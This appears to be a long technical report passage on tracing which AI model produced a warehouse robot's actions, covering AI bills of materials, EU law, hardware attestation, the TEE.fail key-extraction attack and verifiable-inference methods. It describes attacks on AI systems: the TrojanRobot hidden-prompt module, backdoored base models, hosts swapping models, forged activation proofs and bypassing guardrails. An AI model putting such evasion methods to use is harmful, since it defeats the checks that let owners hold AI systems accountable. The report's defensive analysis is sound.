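*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, blames the lack of agreement about what an AIBOM must contain. CycloneDX and SPDX define how to record many facts, but no widely accepted document specifies which ones every supplier should provide. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published 48 fields as "minimum elements" but stated that they are "not mandatory". Some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently.

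As a result, demand is weak. Customers who don't know what to ask for leave the AIBOM out of their contracts, so suppliers have little reason to pay for one. Toolmakers don't know what to build either. If each customer asked for something different, the problem would get worse, because suppliers would have to present the same facts in several ways.

The companies behind the largest commercial models also often treat training data and model ancestry as trade secrets, so this information is missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want the AIBOM to record each gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the field. In the warehouse entry, the supplier would then have to state that it doesn't know what data Base Model Lab used.

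The memo recommends that government contracts first require only that a supplier keep an internal inventory of its models, data and software and answer questions about it. Meanwhile, companies, agencies and researchers would agree on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), and contracts would later require a full AIBOM. The memo's draft law allows 540 days to settle the contents and another 180 to change the purchasing rules, about two years in total.

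Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs, and the memo argues for extending that work to AI. It does not count how many suppliers produce AIBOMs, but it reports that several companies sell AIBOM services and that more than one large contractor claims to be making AIBOMs internally already. The explanation is still plausible, and the Johns Hopkins team had the same problem with undisclosed information when it tried to describe Llama.

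### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

In Europe, the law will create some of this demand. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network, such as an AI-driven warehouse robot. Manufacturers must document a product's components and draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components that the product uses directly. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but market authorities can ask to see it.

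The SBOM duty is not yet in force, because most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A robot sold before that date needs no SBOM under the Act unless someone substantially modifies it later. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days. For a vulnerability, the 14 days begin when a fix is available.

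The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance did not change any of the Act's duties or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

The Act is less clear on whether a model counts as a component for the SBOM. It doesn't list model weights as required SBOM contents. It defines a component as software or hardware meant for integration into a larger system, and software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. The program that runs the policy clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer could argue that the weights are data because they are numbers the program reads.

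The opposite reading has support too. The Act has an article on high-risk AI systems, so it was plainly meant to cover products that contain AI. Garberding (2026), in slides for a university seminar, likewise treats AI systems as products with digital elements. CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include models because AI is software, though a US agency's view does not bind a European regulator. A careful robot maker would list the model in the SBOM, which takes little work and avoids the dispute.

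Even then, the legal minimum would cover much less than the warehouse entry. The policy is a top-level dependency, but the base model its supplier derived it from arguably is not. The Commission can specify the format and contents of SBOMs in a later act, which could settle both points.

The Act covers remote processing, such as a hosted planner, when the product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer designs the software or takes responsibility for it. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components and Dependencies* (2026) distinguishes this processing from built-in components and from outside cloud services. A planner that an independent company sells to many customers probably counts as an outside service. The robot maker would still have to consider the risk of relying on it, but could probably leave its components out of the robot's SBOM.

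### Can a list show which model made a plan?

If the owner has a complete AIBOM for the robot, it is tempting to treat the AIBOM as evidence of where a plan came from. The argument has three premises:

1. The list is complete.
2. The listed model is the one running.
3. The running model made this plan.

If all three are true, the plan came from a listed model. The conclusion is only as well supported as the weakest premise.

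The first premise holds only if the list includes every model and program that can direct the robot. It doesn't depend on listing datasets, although those matter a great deal to someone judging whether the model is safe. The list would have to include a module like the one in the TrojanRobot attack, which renamed objects between the planner and the vision model. An attacker who sold such a module probably wouldn't list its hidden prompt. The owner can compare the AIBOM with the files on the robot's disk and investigate anything extra, but can't do this for a hosted service, where only the list is visible.

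The second premise fails easily, because a supplier writes the AIBOM when it releases the model. A robot that nobody has restarted since an update doesn't match its new AIBOM. A signature check fixes this if the loading program enforces it: it refuses files that fail, loads the same bytes that it checked, and logs the version and time. The owner then has good evidence for the loading claim. (A poisoned original would still pass.)

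That evidence holds only if the owner controls the computer, because an intruder could switch off the check or change the weights afterwards. To detect a replaced loading program, the owner needs hardware that measures which software started. A hosted planner may not expose a file for the owner to hash. A signed AIBOM from the host supports the claim that the host released such a model, but not that its servers had loaded it at the time of the accident.

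Neither the list nor the signature is evidence for the third premise. Suppose the robot checked and loaded the right policy at 8 a.m., and the arm made its harmful movement at 2 p.m. The movement may have come from the policy, an operator using the remote controls, or an intruder sending commands straight to the motors. The owner could rule out the last two if access rules allow only the policy program to command the arm and the logs show that nobody overrode those rules. The evidence for the conclusion would then come from the access rules and logs, with the AIBOM supplying only the model's name.

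Sharif describes the same gap in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Model signing covers stored files but not outputs, and Sharif writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version. Sharif also writes that CycloneDX and SPDX offer no cryptographic verification, which is fair for a model's ancestry but too strong for files, because their hashes can be checked.

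Signing every output would not prove which model produced it. The software that Radanliev and colleagues built already puts a hash of each result into a signed AIBOM. A robot could do the same with every action chunk, and nobody could later change the chunk or the model's name without invalidating the signature. But the key holder could still name the wrong model when signing, as with subtasks signed by the planner's host.

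Defenders of AIBOMs can reply that they never promised to identify a plan's source. Friedman and Leiserson say that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system's behaviour at a given moment. They want AIBOMs for faster responses to bad news and for better contracts, and AIBOMs can serve those purposes well even if the second and third premises are uncertain.

A company with an SBOM for each of its 500 robots could search for the versions affected by the LeRobot flaw and list the suspect machines within minutes. Without SBOMs, somebody would have to inspect the robots or ask every supplier. The company could also search the pedigree field for robots whose policies derive from a backdoored base model. Both searches would still find most of the affected robots if the records had a few gaps, but a single gap can make it impossible to prove which model caused an accident.

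A bill of materials in a contract gives the buyer something definite to enforce. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a difference between it and the delivered product can be a breach in itself. If the policy supplier promised one adapter and the robot's load log shows another, the warehouse owner has a claim against the supplier, even if nobody establishes which model moved the arm.

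## Remote attestation of the computer that runs the model

A signature check on the robot is only as reliable as the program that performs it. Remote attestation starts the check in hardware instead. A protected part of the computer records hashes of the software as it loads and signs the record with a key that ordinary programs cannot read. A remote party can then compare the record with what should have loaded. This gives the owner evidence of what the computer loaded, and a more elaborate version can also provide evidence of what it computed.

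### From a hardware key to a signed report

The chain of trust begins with a short program that the chip's maker fixed in read-only memory, and a secret stored in the chip. Engineers call these the hardware root of trust, because nothing else in the machine checks them. At start-up, the fixed program begins a process called measured boot. It hashes the first piece of replaceable software, saves the hash and runs that software, which does the same for the next piece, and so on towards the operating system.

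The hashes go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip or a protected program that stores keys and measurements. A TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into these PCRs and can only extend them:

PCR_new = h(PCR_old ‖ h(component))

Here h is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and their loading order, so a malicious program cannot erase the entry that an earlier stage made for it. On request, the TPM signs the PCR values. A certificate for the TPM's built-in endorsement key lets the checker confirm that a genuine TPM made the signature.

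Secure boot follows the same chain, but each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. This blocks unapproved software but sends a remote owner no evidence of what loaded. Measured boot records that evidence for all software, approved or not, without blocking any of it. For example, an old bootloader with a known flaw may still have a valid signature and pass secure boot, but comparing its hash in a measured-boot report with the expected value would reveal it.

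In the Internet Engineering Task Force's RATS architecture (Remote Attestation Procedures, published as RFC 9334), the computer being checked, called the attester, produces evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to accept a plan. For the hosted planner, the attester is the host's server and the relying party is the warehouse owner. The owner can run the verifier or use someone else's, but a dishonest verifier could approve anything. *ESAU* (2026) is an attestation protocol for swarms of connected devices when the owner does not trust the cloud verifier.

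According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), the attestation report's signature must lead back to the hardware manufacturer's certificate, its measurement must match a trusted list, and it must contain the nonce, a random number that the relying party has just sent. Without the nonce, a compromised server could replay a report from before the break-in.

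### A planner inside a confidential virtual machine

Measured boot is not enough on a cloud server, because the host's administrators can change programs after start-up. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The rest of the machine cannot read its contents or alter them without being detected. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE large enough for a whole operating system. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has.

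A large planner also needs a GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts its connections to the processor and to other GPUs. The verifier receives an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of reports passes. The older H100 lacks this protection for its own memory and its links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the server's processor must still have a TEE and that the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, must support the arrangement.

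Suppose the planner's host wants to give the warehouse evidence for each subtask. It starts a confidential virtual machine from a published disk image, and the processor measures the image. A program inside the virtual machine loads and hashes the weights, adapter, system prompt and settings, then adds the hashes to the attested record. The program then generates a signing key that exists only in protected memory. When the warehouse sends a nonce, the processor signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the matching public key.

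*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this binding for encrypted connections. Without it, the host could show a genuine report from one machine while another machine answered the requests. With it, the warehouse knows that whoever holds the key is inside the measured environment. The program can then sign each answer itself:

σ = Sign(k, [h(m), h(u, o), r, a, n])

Here k is the key made inside the TEE and n is a nonce, new for each request. As before, m is the configuration, u the instruction, o the observation, r the random numbers and a the output. Bicakci proposes a similar record for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The record links the model, the scoring rules and the result to hashes of the original submission and the cleaned-up input.

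### What Jetson Thor can report

Nvidia's documentation covers much of the chain for the Jetson Thor, the robot computer from the earlier speed comparisons. According to Nvidia's *Firmware TPM*, the Thor's TPM is a program, so the robot needs no extra chip. The program runs in TrustZone, a TEE that divides an Arm processor into a normal and a secure half. Nvidia lists remote attestation among the TPM's uses.

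The robot's builder has to set this up. A separate TPM chip comes with a certificate from its maker, but a firmware TPM has to be given one while the robot is being manufactured. According to an earlier edition of the page, for the Orin computers, the robot maker, its customer or an outside specialist can handle this step. The TPM's endorsement key is derived from a secret number in each computer's fuses, and Nvidia tells whoever generated that number to discard it. A company that kept it along with the other inputs could recreate the key and sign false reports. A warehouse owner who distrusts the robot maker would therefore want someone else to issue the certificates.

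Secure boot also requires work by the builder. Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* has the builder generate signing keys and burn a hash of the public keys into the chip's fuses. The burn is permanent, so Nvidia recommends preparing all 16 possible keys beforehand. The builder then enrols more keys for the software that starts the operating system. The guide also gives commands for checking whether secure boot is on. An owner should run them, since a robot with a Thor may have left the factory with secure boot off.

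For measured boot, Nvidia's *Device-Side Operations* provides a tool that calculates the expected value of the first PCR from five boot images. The builder obtains the other expected values from a log of the start-up process. An attestation program such as Keylime can then automatically compare a robot's PCRs with these values. Nvidia's procedure covers only the boot software, so the owner can't learn from a clean report which VLA policy the robot loaded.

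A robot maker could add the policy. The loading program would hash the weights and settings, extend a spare PCR with the result, and only then load the same bytes. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can also hash files as programs open them and record the values in the TPM. Either way, the boot measurements have to cover everything up to and including the loading program, or an intruder could replace it with one that records the right hash and loads the wrong file.

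The policy still runs outside the protected area. When a customer asked on Nvidia's developer forum about confidential computing on the Thor's GPU, the reply in *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* was that it seemed to be only for separate, plug-in GPUs. TrustZone is too limited to run the policy instead. *TEE-X* (2026) ran a vision model in TrustZone on an older Jetson, but with one processor core, no GPU and a small reserved area of memory. A policy with billions of weights that has to produce a chunk every second needs far more. Attestation on a Thor can therefore support the claim that the robot loaded a certain policy, but no TEE protects the policy while it runs.

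### The argument for the computation claim

The hosted planner can go further. The argument that its attested configuration computed a subtask has five premises:

1. The hardware key that signs the reports is safe.
2. The measurement covers the whole model configuration.
3. The expected values are public and current.
4. The key that signs answers never leaves the TEE.
5. The signature binds this input, this output and a fresh nonce.

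The argument also assumes that the measured program runs the model and signs only what the model returns. A program written to sign any text the host gives it would have a stable measurement too. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes more generally that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is benign. Somebody has to read the source code and then compile it to check that it yields the published measurement. This comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that everyone who compiles the source gets an identical program.

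If these premises hold, the conclusion follows without the warehouse having to rerun the model. But each premise faces a serious objection, and a 2025 attack has weakened the argument the most.

### TEE.fail and the hardware key

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed an attack on the TEEs in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. This team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

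The memory traffic is encrypted deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. To sign a report, Intel's software fills a table with precomputed values and then reads entries from it in an order that depends on a secret number. The researchers recorded each entry's ciphertext as the software wrote the table, then matched these recordings to the entries it later read. A single signing operation was enough to recover the secret number and, from it, the attestation key. They also had to modify the operating system, which an operator of the machine can do.

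The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The team could use it to sign reports for software running with no protection. They could also present another computer's Nvidia report as their own, and they ran a language-model service that passed Nvidia's attestation from outside any TEE. A dishonest planner host could use the same method to substitute a cheaper model. On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, so a verifier can't assume that the key used to sign answers stays in the TEE.

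Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also indicated to the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these enclaves are supposed to resist.

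How much a valid attestation report proves depends on who owns the server. If the planner's company rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, its staff can't reach the memory sockets, so forging a report would require the provider's help. If the company runs its own data centre, a valid report is much weaker evidence, because the company that the warehouse wants to check has physical access to the machine.

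The available remedies all establish where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. They also suggest that customers could accept only processors on a list of known ones. In a notice on two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) advises relying parties to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and explains that owners can identify the platforms they control by the certificates they hold. These measures are sensible, but they require trusting the cloud operator's guards and technicians as well as the chip.

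One of the earlier attacks, Battering RAM, let an intruder read and write protected memory. Intel says an integrity mode on its newer server processors adds protection against such tampering. TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, so a check for altered memory would not by itself stop it.

Even without an attack, the owner must trust the chip's manufacturer to rely on attestation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which argues for mathematical proofs instead, objects that a TEE depends on the vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to leaks. It also notes that GPU attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a planner running on those would need another kind of evidence. In attestation's defence, the warehouse already trusts chip makers in other ways, and a chip maker has less reason than the planner's host to lie about which model answered.

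### Gaps in the measurement

The processor's measurement covers the software present when the virtual machine starts. A weights file of many gigabytes typically loads afterwards, and the adapter and system prompt may too. If the measured program doesn't hash these files, the host can change the model without changing the measurement. The program can prevent this by accepting only files with listed hashes, and anyone who can read its source code can check whether it does.

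Attestation can also miss firmware. According to *FAARM* (2025), on computers with Arm's Mali GPUs, the main operating system can generally load the GPU's firmware without any check. An intruder who controls that system could install malicious firmware even where a TEE protects the GPU's memory. A robot with such a computer could send a correct report about its main processor while its GPU ran tampered firmware. The paper proposes having the processor's most privileged software check the firmware's signature before any protected GPU task runs.

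A measurement can also become outdated. Suppose the warehouse robot starts cleanly at 8 a.m. and an intruder changes the policy's weights in memory at noon. At 2 p.m., the TPM will still sign the morning's values with a fresh nonce, because nothing has extended the PCRs since. The nonce shows that the report is new, but the measurements in it are still from 8 a.m. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) states that attestation certifies what software is installed but does not guarantee what the device then computes.

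A confidential virtual machine narrows this gap because the hardware keeps outside software from changing the model in memory, though a bug in the program inside could still let an attacker in. For small devices, that paper uses proof of execution. The verifier sends a challenge, and the device runs a named function on a given input. The device's root of trust monitors the run, aborts it if anything interferes, and signs a proof only if the function finishes. This is much closer to what the warehouse owner wants. But it relies on the protected half of a microcontroller, and running a VLA policy on a Thor's GPU is a far larger computation.

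Another option is to monitor the machine as it works. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system that watches AI agents on supercomputers and compares their file access, network connections and tool use with a list of what each task permits. Checking every second, it detected all four types of attack the team tried. In one experiment, rules about permitted behaviour caught 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. On a robot, similar monitoring might catch a program that opens an unapproved policy file. It would not show which weights produced a particular movement, and an intruder with full control of the operating system might be able to switch it off.

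### Closed weights

For an open model, the owner can download the weights, hash them and compare the result with the attested value. *FlashProve-Next* notes that customers who buy access to a closed planner never hold the weights. A signed measurement is therefore of little use to them, because they have nothing to compare it with.

The company can publish the hash without revealing the weights. The warehouse could then tell whether Friday's subtasks came from the same planner as Monday's, or from the version it had spent months testing. An auditor with confidential access could also confirm that the hash belongs to the model that passed a safety assessment. Bicakci's design depends on this kind of arrangement, because applicants who saw the scoring model could tailor their proposals to it. The warehouse cannot establish from the hash alone that the weights are those of the model the company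 names, but knowing that the model didn't change is still useful in an accident investigation.

The list of expected values must also be current. A host that updates its serving software every week must publish new measurements every week, and the owner's verifier must accept them promptly or the robot will reject good plans. Old values must come off the list, or the host could return to a version with a known flaw and still pass attestation.

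### Signing keys, nonces and false pictures

The premise about the answer-signing key fails if the program inside the TEE leaks the key. A program that serves a large model contains a lot of code, and an attacker who finds a way to run commands inside it could copy the key and sign answers from anywhere. The program can limit the damage by creating a new key each time it starts and keeping it only briefly. The connection from the warehouse should also end inside the TEE. If it ends at the host's ordinary gateway, the host can read and alter requests, though anyone who compared the hashes could detect a changed request from the signature over the input.

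An attacker could reuse genuine answers if the signature left out the input or the nonce. Including both lets a robot reject an answer to a different request and lets an investigator see which images the planner received. The signature must cover the entire request, so that a poisoned soft prompt sent from the robot appears in the record as part of the input.

Attestation doesn't show that the camera images were true, because the TEE would correctly attest an answer to a doctored picture. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes the same limit in SROS2, which protects robot messages once they enter its communication system but can't establish whether the data matches the robot's physical state. Attestation shows only that a model produced an output from the observation it received, so an owner who wants to know why the arm moved has to investigate the camera separately.

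### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a working system that applies attestation to individual answers from an online AI agent. It is designed to let users check that the agent's developer really ran a stated guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, actions and answers. The developer puts the open-source guardrail in a TEE, where the hardware measures it, and then loads the private agent behind it. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement along with a hash of the user's input and the answer. The user can check this proof offline, and the developer's prompts stay secret.

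The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the signature traces back to Amazon's own certificate. In simulated attacks, the check detected all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed report and all 100 changes to the answer. The table gives average times in milliseconds, first for questions about content safety and then for questions about factual accuracy.

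| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety guardrail | 421 | 547 | 29.7% |
| Answer, content-safety test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38.0% |
| Fact-checking guardrail | 15,964 | 20,408 | 27.8% |
| Answer, fact-checking test | 1,930 | 2,408 | 24.8% |
| Creating the signed report | – | 98 | – |
| Checking the report | – | 5 | – |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, but the four increases average 30%, and 34% matches the increase in the content-safety test alone. Answer times varied widely between requests, so the exact percentage matters little. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole software environment in memory, but that was still only 19.2 cents, compared with about one cent.

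Waiting 98 milliseconds for a report would matter little for a planner that sends the warehouse a subtask every ten seconds, but it would take up a tenth of the available time for a policy that produces a chunk every second. A TEE can avoid most of this delay by attesting its signing key once and then signing answers with it, because an ordinary digital signature takes far less than 98 milliseconds.

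The paper warns against treating proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and the content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe examples in the paper's test. Because its code is public, a malicious developer can search for harmful answers that it lets through. A flaw in the measured program may also allow the unmeasured agent to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To reduce that risk, the paper suggests loading the agent only as prompts, with no executable code, and asking for guardrails that the wider community has tested.

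A robot owner should also not infer from the attestation which model produced the agent's answers. Those answers came from GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the content-safety model also ran elsewhere. The attestation shows which service the program was written to call, and the program can check that service's certificate, but the measurement does not cover the model behind the service. In the warehouse, a system like this could prove that a safety filter had checked a subtask, but not which planner wrote it.

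### What robot customers can obtain

Some general AI services already offer attestation. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. Anthropic has also published a design for confidential inference. A robot company could run an open-weight planner on a service that offers attestation and pass the attestation reports to its customers.

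It is unclear whether any robot maker or provider of robot models does so yet. The documentation for Gemini Robotics ER 2 gives customers a model name without a hash. Nvidia supplies robot makers with the parts for a boot report but lets them decide whether to show it to buyers. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) tested TPM attestation on working ROS 2 robots. The attestation was meant to stop unknown machines from joining the fleet under a false identity, so the TPM confirmed which robot was connecting and how it had started, but not which policy it ran.

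A warehouse buying Thor-based robots could still require attestation in the contract. The maker would have to switch on secure boot, have an independent party certify each TPM, publish expected values with every update, and add the policy's hash to the measurements. Of these steps, adding the hash would help most after an accident.

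## Proofs and recomputation that tie an output to a model

Attestation depends on hardware that the planner's host may be able to tamper with, so the warehouse owner could check the calculation instead. Verifiable inference is any method that lets a client check that a stated model computed an output from a stated input. The simplest way is to run the model again and compare the results. The owner can do this for the policy, whose file is on the robot, but not for the planner, whose weights stay with the host. Even someone with the weights may get different numbers from a second run.

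### Why two honest runs differ

Models mostly calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 doesn't fit and rounds down both times, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

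The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable token, yet it gave 80 different answers.

Software that fixes the order of the additions can remove much of this variation on a given type of chip, and a checker can then require an exact match. The exact replays of π0.5 described earlier show that a robot policy can be repeatable too. When the machines differ, the checker has to allow enough tolerance for honest providers to pass, but not so much that a cheaper model also passes.

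### Replay with a shared seed

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the checker also needs the random numbers. Many serving programs generate these from a seed, a starting number that always leads to the same sequence. For each possible token i, the program calculates

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

and picks the token with the largest z. Here ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, g_i is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much chance matters.

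In the method Token-DiFR, the provider and the checker agree on the seed. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model and calculates z at every position. It then compares the token it would have picked, t̂, with the one it received, t*:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

δ is zero if the tokens match, and small if rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen. A different model produces larger values more often. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. It can process the whole answer at once, so checking typically has three to five times the throughput of generation, and the provider does no extra work.

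Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model rounded to 4 bits from the original. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the checker had to allow more variation. With one Qwen model, this made it difficult to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

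A subtask such as "pick up the blue box" has about six tokens, so the warehouse would need about 50 subtasks, or eight minutes of work, to collect 300 tokens. The owner could detect that the host had been running a rounded planner all morning, but a single subtask would usually contain too little evidence unless its words were ones the real planner would almost never choose.

Rinberg and colleagues developed the same score at around the same time and added a version for software that picks tokens by a different rule. They also propose running the check on a separate, isolated server. The planner's company could do this without releasing its weights, but the warehouse would have to trust whoever ran that server.

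### Hashes of the activations

The provider can supply more evidence per token by sending a summary of the model's activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that tolerates small rounding differences. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because a single such difference would change it completely.

Every 32 tokens, the server takes the activations from the model's last layer and finds the 128 largest, since rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial with 128 two-byte coefficients. This summary takes 258 bytes, including two more needed for decoding. The checker runs its own copy of the model on the text and compares its largest activations with the summary. For bfloat16, it allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in exponent, which sets a number's rough size. Where the exponents agree, the remaining digits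 must be close on average.

In tests on three language models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Honest runs still passed when the type of GPU changed or when several GPUs shared the work differently. Karvonen and colleagues object that TOPLOC's single threshold misses smaller changes, such as rounded weights. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens, so it could check a single subtask.

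However, a server can calculate activations for text the model never generated. An intruder could write a harmful subtask, run it through the real planner and attach a valid summary of the activations. Shared-seed replay makes this much harder, because the text must also match the tokens that the seed would have picked. A warehouse that wants to check single subtasks for such forgeries should therefore ask for both activation summaries and shared-seed replay.

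### Zero-knowledge proofs

Both kinds of replay require a checker with the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which for the warehouse's planner would go as follows:

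1. The planner's company publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. Engineers express the model's calculation as a circuit of simple arithmetic steps. From this circuit, a program generates a proving key and a verification key, both of which are public.
3. For each request, the host computes the subtask and uses the proving key and the secret weights to make a proof.
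4. The warehouse checks the proof against the request, the subtask and the verification key.

If the proof system is sound, the host can't feasibly make a valid proof for a false result. The warehouse learns nothing about the weights and needs no special hardware. As with a published hash, the warehouse still has to know that the commitment belongs to the promised planner.

These circuits normally work with whole numbers, so the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) represents all of a DeepSeek model's parameters as integers. Its proofs apply to this integer version, which may give different answers from the floating-point version a host would normally run. *FlashProve-Next* cites one system whose converted model agreed with the ordinary one on only about 85% of next tokens. The host would have to serve the integer version for its proofs to match the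 robot's subtasks.

Making a proof is also slow, because the prover does a lot of cryptographic computation for every step of the calculation. The closest application to robots is *Hermes Seal* (2026), which concerns communications between autonomous vehicles. It cites 20 to 30 seconds to prove one run of VGG16, an image classifier much smaller than a robot policy.

### Opening a random path through the network

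A faster approach is to check only a small, random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) does this with Merkle trees. To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes each piece of data, then hashes those hashes together in groups until only one hash, the root, remains. Someone with the root can check any one piece using a short list of hashes, without seeing the rest of the data.

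The planner's company first publishes the root of a tree built from the weights. For each request, the protocol then has four steps:

1. The server runs the model, builds a second tree from all the activations, and sends its root with the output.
2. The client replies with a random number. This selects a path through the network, from one output neuron to one of the neurons feeding it, and so on back to the input.
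3. The server reveals the weights and activations needed to recalculate each neuron on the path, along with the hashes that link them to the two roots.
4. The client recalculates each neuron with a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i), where a is an activation, w is a weight and φ is a fixed function. It accepts the output if every result matches.

The server has to send its root before it learns the path, or it could prepare correct values for that path alone. In practice, the comparison also has to allow for rounding differences.

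Llama-2-7B and its chat version have very similar weights. In a comparison of the two, the average difference along the sampled paths was about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. The researchers also tried to forge activations that would pass the test with the wrong model. In about 3.5 million path checks, the difference never fell below 0.37.

These results cover a server that runs a different model or tries one of the forgeries tested, but they do not rule out a more careful attack. If the server alters a single neuron in a layer of N, checking a random path detects the change with a probability of at most 1/N. With 4,096 neurons in the layer, the client would need to check about 12,000 paths per request for a 95% chance of detection. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which a company with a closed model may refuse to allow.

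### Recomputing one block in a TEE

The provider can keep its weights private by having a trusted execution environment (TEE) recompute part of the work. A whole model may not fit in the TEE's memory, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into blocks of consecutive layers. Its system, AFTUNE, runs the model on ordinary GPUs and saves the activations at the edges of each block. The provider sends the client hashes of these activations. Later, the client picks a block at random. A TEE at the provider loads that block's weights and saved input, recomputes the output, and reports whether it matches.

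An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers has eight blocks of four layers. If the host replaced the whole model, checking any one block should reveal the replacement, but if the host tampered with only one block, a single random check would find the tampering one time in eight.

Rounding errors build up across the layers in a block. With bfloat16, they grew large enough to hide deliberate changes to the activations that altered the model's answer. Switching to float32 reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and Jin and colleagues recommend it as the minimum precision for checking inference. Float32 takes twice as much memory as bfloat16, so a host would have to give up some speed or capacity.

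AFTUNE also covers fine-tuning, which could help address a weakness in the policy supplier's bill of materials. A customer who has hashed the list of demonstrations can check whether a cloud provider trained on them. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, recording the evidence made fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower. Like a signed build record, the check would not detect demonstrations poisoned beforehand.

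AFTUNE needs a TEE only for the audit, but the owner still has to trust the TEE. A host that can extract its attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could forge the result.

### FlashProve-Next

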